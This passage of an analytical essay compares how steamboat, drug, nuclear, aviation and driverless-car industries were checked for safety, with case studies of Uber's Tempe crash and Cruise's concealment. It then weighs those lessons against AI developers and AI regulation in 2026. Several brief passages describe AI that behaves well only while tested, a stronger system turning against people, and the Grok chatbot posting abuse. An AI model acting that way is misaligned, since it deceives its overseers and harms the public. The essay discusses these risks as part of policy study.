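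In 1848 Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, proposed making shareholders in steamboat companies personally liable and letting the heirs of dead passengers sue. Congress chose inspection instead, and in its 1852 law it also granted the owners' request to drop a rule that treated any explosion as evidence of negligence. Burke had heard that this rule was driving responsible owners out of the business and leaving it to less responsible ones. If so, the rule had made matters worse, because it deterred only owners with something to lose.

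Liability is a weaker deterrent when risks are hidden, even if the firm is rich enough to pay damages. Heart attacks are common, so a patient who had taken Vioxx could seldom prove that the drug had caused one. Merck settled most of the American lawsuits in 2007 for $4.85 billion, about as much as two years of Vioxx sales at their peak. Similarly, an insurer can't charge a careless firm more if it can't see the carelessness, and a firm's reputation doesn't suffer until the danger becomes public.

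### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but regulators temporarily shut other reactors of similar design and stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. Every utility with a reactor could see that a worse accident at another company's plant might close its own. That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

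The institute sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. It keeps the grades from the public but discusses them with the utilities' chief executives, so they know which of their colleagues is endangering the rest. The industry's own insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute dealt with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then complained to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Pressure from other utilities had achieved little until the regulator shut the plant.

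Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The institute was not solely responsible for this improvement, because the regulator tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The institute also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of steel to hold back the pressure.

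In theoretical models of races, a disaster that hurts every competitor equally gives none of them a reason to slow down. Nuclear utilities reacted differently, probably because they were not racing. Most were local monopolies in 1979, so they could admit mistakes to each other without losing customers.

### Speed and decay

| Check | How soon it acted | Did a disaster have to come first? | How it weakens |
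|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspection | 14 years from the first bill to a weak law, 28 to a strong one | Yes, to pass each law | Lax or corrupt local inspectors |
| Drug approval | Before each sale, but 32 years after the first drug law | Yes, to pass the law | Pressure for quick reviews |
| Crash-test ratings | Within months of publication | Not for each car, but many people had died before testing began | Carmakers design for the test |
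| Liability | Usually years | Yes, every time | Poor defendants, hidden harm, legal limits |
| Insurance and reputation | Days to months | Usually | Short memories, or insurers withdrawing |
| Nuclear self-policing | 9 months | Yes | Missed warnings, dependence on the regulator |

Inspection, approval and crash tests can catch a dangerous product before it hurts anyone, whereas firms become liable only after a product has hurt someone. Legislators created inspection and approval only after people had died, but the rules then applied to every later boat or drug.

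Rules also weaken in the years after the disaster that produced them. The FAA delegated more and more of its work to Boeing, and the Interior Department is now reuniting the offshore agencies that it separated after Deepwater Horizon. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data.

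Firms sometimes support safety rules instead of lobbying to weaken them. Large meatpackers opposed federal inspection in 1906 until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* frightened their customers. Lindsey describes how they then supported it on condition that taxpayers paid for it, partly because official inspection could restore public trust. Mashaw found that some steamboat owners went further, asking for inspections even though their boats were exempt from the 1852 law, and that some of these owners refused to hire unlicensed engineers.

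## How far do these cases bear on AI developers?

Driverless cars are the closest industrial precedent for today's AI race. The product is itself an AI system, several companies spent billions of dollars trying to launch it first, and regulators had few rules ready.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the last six seconds:

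1. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. It could no longer avoid one, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash. It relied on the employee to act.
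3. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, too late to do anything useful. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's safety culture. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff and no safety department. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Some staff objected on safety grounds, as Morris reported in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (2018). The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised how easily people stop paying attention to a car that drives itself. Uber had caught 18 of the employees in its cars breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, yet it seldom checked the videos from inside the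 cars.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The technical conflict was real, but Uber cut corners by testing on public roads before solving it. Within nine months of the crash, Uber solved it by changing its radar's frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority.

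The evidence of pressure comes mostly from anonymous employees. Matousek and Bort report in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that these employees said the unit's leaders wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth demonstration ride. A longer Business Insider investigation describes a document from November 2017 that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The engineers cited safety, since a false alarm could make the car stop suddenly in traffic, but the change also made the ride smoother.

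The leaders' immediate worry was therefore that their own chief executive would close the unit, not that customers would choose another company. But they feared he would close it because it was so far behind Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Competition contributed to the crash indirectly, much as it contributed to Boeing's decisions on pilot training.

Insufficient oversight by Arizona also contributed to Herzberg's death, according to the NTSB. California had stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco in December 2016, soon after one of its cars ran a red light, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had much looser requirements. Steamboat owners could similarly choose a port with a lenient inspector.

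### Cruise's race with Waymo

Competitive pressure is easier to find at Cruise, which was 80% owned by General Motors (GM). Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated the smaller Lyft, according to a Slashdot summary of The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023). Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, before Waymo did, and planned to reach ten cities by the end of 2023. The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024) quoted Craig Glidden, who became Cruise's president after the collision, as saying that the company had been "really moving fast and other competitors were not".

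Cruise employees disagreed about whether the cars were ready, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews 2024). One said that the cars were not ready and that staff had said so. Another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the launch and at first reduced or stopped the fleet over small problems. A third said that by 2023 Vogt was deciding at night, more or less on the spot, where to send more cars.

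On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff learned of the dragging early the next morning. They did not mention it in a video call with NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its written report that afternoon and from another report ten days after the collision. Cruise admitted all this in a 2024 agreement with prosecutors, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

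It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. A law firm that Cruise hired found no intent to mislead regulators and blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). But Cruise later accepted a charge of filing a false record with intent to influence an investigation. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) reports that Cruise gave state regulators an edited video, but the Justice Department says that NHTSA received the full one the day after the collision. Sending the full video seems inconsistent with trying to hide what happened, though Cruise's failure to correct its written reports is harder to excuse.

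California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the collision. Cruise then took all its cars off American roads, Vogt resigned and the company laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Its criminal fine was $500,000, and it paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million. Those sums were small next to the more than $10 billion GM had put into Cruise, but without the permit the company could not do business in its main city.

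Competition with Waymo probably explains much of Cruise's haste, and having more cars on the road raised the chance of an unusual collision. No evidence links the software fault itself to that competition. Staying silent about the dragging would have protected Cruise's permit whether or not it had a competitor.

### Did the safer companies win?

Waymo expanded more slowly, on the same streets and against the same competitor. Its own figures from June 2025, quoted in a16z's *Social robots that save lives*, show 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. (a16z, a venture capital firm, has invested in Waymo.) By then, its cars had driven fewer than 100 million miles without a human driver. Americans have about one road death per 80 million miles, so this was too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. However, Waymo recalled its software because cars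 were passing stopped school buses, and officials in Austin reported more cases after an earlier fix, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla and finds that success was "strongly correlated with safety". They believe safety caused the success, and the timing of Cruise's decline supports them. Within a month of hiding the dragging, Cruise went from being Waymo's main competitor to having no cars on the road, and it never recovered. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the time and money required and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (Krisher, *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle unit*, 2024). GM did not mention safety, but the market had become harder for Cruise partly because Waymo had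 gained a year on it.

The evidence on Uber is weaker. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, almost three years after Herzberg's death, when the pandemic had sharply reduced its main business. The unit had also been far behind its competitors before the crash.

Four companies are very few. If success had nothing to do with safety, the safest of the four would still come first one time in four. Their owners' wealth also predicts the outcome, at least as well as safety does:

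| Company | Profit of the company or its owner | Safety record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $60 billion (2022) | Best of the four | Market leader |
| Tesla | $13 billion (2022) | Disputed, with many lawsuits | Still competing |
| Cruise | $10 billion (2022) | One serious injury, then concealment | Closed |
| Uber | Loss of $7 billion (2020) | One death | Sold its unit |

GM lost about $2 billion on Cruise in 2022, according to Understanding AI's *Kyle Vogt exits Cruise, leaving Waymo as the clear robotaxi leader*. That was a fifth of GM's profit for the year but would have been only about 3% of the profit of Alphabet, Waymo's parent, so Alphabet could afford to wait. Waymo had also started earlier than the others, and in race models a company with a long lead has less reason to take risks. Waymo's caution may therefore have been a result of its lead and Alphabet's money, rather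 than the cause of its lead.

The comparison also leaves out companies that failed without a scandal. Argo AI had no crash as notorious as Uber's or Cruise's, but Ford and Volkswagen closed the joint venture in 2022 (CBT News, *Robotaxi startups Waymo and Cruise press on while other AV companies fold*).

Tesla fits the claim least well. Fortune (2023) called it shrewd of Tesla to require customers to supervise its driving software at all times. The requirement also makes it easier to blame the customer for a crash. In 2024 NHTSA linked foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes, and in August 2025 a Florida jury ordered the company to pay $243 million over a death in 2019. Tesla was still worth more than $1 trillion at the end of 2025, partly because investors expected it to succeed with robotaxis. It had started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with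 an employee in each car. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they do not yet know how much Tesla's attitude to safety will hurt the company.

Cruise is therefore good evidence that carelessness can ruin a company, but the four companies together are weak evidence that it usually does. The punishment also came from a regulator rather than from passengers leaving in protest, and Cruise might have kept driving in the states where nobody could suspend a permit.

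### What AI developers share with these companies

The conditions that economic theory associates with corner-cutting are mostly present in AI. The leading developer can win customers, investors and scarce researchers. Buyers cannot inspect a model for dangerous behaviour any more than airline passengers can inspect flight software. Much of the potential harm would fall on people who never chose the product. The victims in Tempe and San Francisco were pedestrians, and the victims of a cyberattack or epidemic that AI made easier to cause would also be outsiders.

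AI's faults can be hidden from the developer too. In March 2023 a Cruise car drove into the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected laser measurements that showed the correct position, according to *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former safety adviser at NHTSA. The article argues that chatbots and driverless cars fail in similarly unpredictable ways, and predicts that companies will cut corners unless governments regulate them.

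The comparison with Boeing and Ford is inexact because they had known fixes available. Boeing could have connected a second sensor, and Ford could have fitted a $15 package to the Pinto. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for some dangers of advanced AI, such as a model that behaves well only while someone is testing it. A developer could therefore take every known precaution and still release something dangerous. If competition causes harm in such a case, it does so by pushing developers ahead of what anyone understands. The older disasters include few examples of this, and the Comet airliner is perhaps the closest.

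### Can AI have its own FAA?

The aviation and car industries had three advantages that AI developers mostly lack. Regulators could ground an aircraft or recall a car. Investigators could measure failures by counting crashes per flight or per mile, and could usually find the faulty part. And each accident was small enough for the industry to survive and learn from, as when Boeing rewrote the 737 MAX's software after the crashes. Driverless cars have the same advantages on a smaller scale, since one injury in San Francisco stopped a whole fleet.

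In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, societies built these advantages and can build them again. Early carmakers did not consider safety their responsibility, and changing that took decades of standards. They think AI mostly does harm when people use it, for example in a hospital or a truck, so the regulators of hospitals and trucks are well placed to control it. Careless use also tends to hurt people nearby, which gives each government a reason to regulate even if other countries do not. They concede that a company could become so powerful that its failure would be catastrophic, and that AI could spread too quickly for regulators to keep up, but they had seen no sign of such rapid spread in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

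The difficulty with Narayanan and Kapoor's plan is that no hospital or transport regulator supervises an AI company's own laboratory. In its reply, the AI Futures Project expects the most important early users of advanced AI to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. A company needs no approval from another industry's regulator to have its models do AI research, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project also argues that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users rather than on careful hospitals, and cites a survey in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, but those doctors did not wait for their hospitals or a regulator to approve its use.

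Sector rules also need a government able to write them. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the American government is bad at ordinary policymaking and has taken no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing. The United States took 28 years to get from its first steamboat bill to an effective steamboat law. Even good rules for AI may come too late if they take that long.

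### One chance or many?

The AI Futures Project reads the same advantages as a warning. It expects AI to begin improving itself soon, and thinks people may get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers normally learn from failures, but that nobody could learn from the failure of an AI able to kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems would not show that a stronger one is safe, because a system that cannot yet overpower people may behave differently from one that can. On this view, the history of aviation is a reason for despair about AI, because it took many crashes to make flying safe.

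The strongest reply is that this argument assumes, without proving it, that the first serious failure will also be the last. In every historical case, there were warnings first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because people will not trust a system with important decisions until it has done well at lesser ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. The argument is also very hard to test against any record, past or future, because it holds that good behaviour in tests proves nothing and that we can learn little from failures in weak systems.

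Current AI does fail in public, in ways that people survive. After an update in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project cites the incident as evidence that Grok's owner released the update without proper testing. It could equally be evidence that people get warnings. However, the chatbot was soon back online, and millions of users kept asking it questions.

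The older cases give some support to both sides. Early warnings were plentiful before the DC-10 and Challenger accidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the organisations responsible mostly explained them away. They made proper repairs only after a disaster had killed people and left everyone else able to insist on changes. A survivable AI disaster could lead to repairs in the same way, though only after terrible harm. If the disaster were not survivable, preventing it would depend on acting on early warnings, which organisations under pressure have a poor record of doing. The historical cases cannot show which kind of disaster is more likely, because that depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly.

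### The checks in December 2026

By December 2026, AI developers faced more government control than Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay described, though much of it was improvised. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one.

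An order to withdraw a model works like the grounding of an aircraft, which did more than any other check to change Boeing. But Boeing knew which faults it had to correct. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its AI testing framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what a model had to do to pass. The steamboat law of 1838 had a similar weakness because it required inspections without defining a safe boiler.

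Kapoor and Narayanan consider pre-release testing a fairly mild measure, and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They object to going much further, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They would rather focus on protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets. That would help against criminals who misuse AI, but it is less clear that it would help when a developer rushes to release a dangerous system.

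The European Union has come closer to the kind of rules that Narayanan and Kapoor favour, in which duties depend on how people use AI. Its AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).
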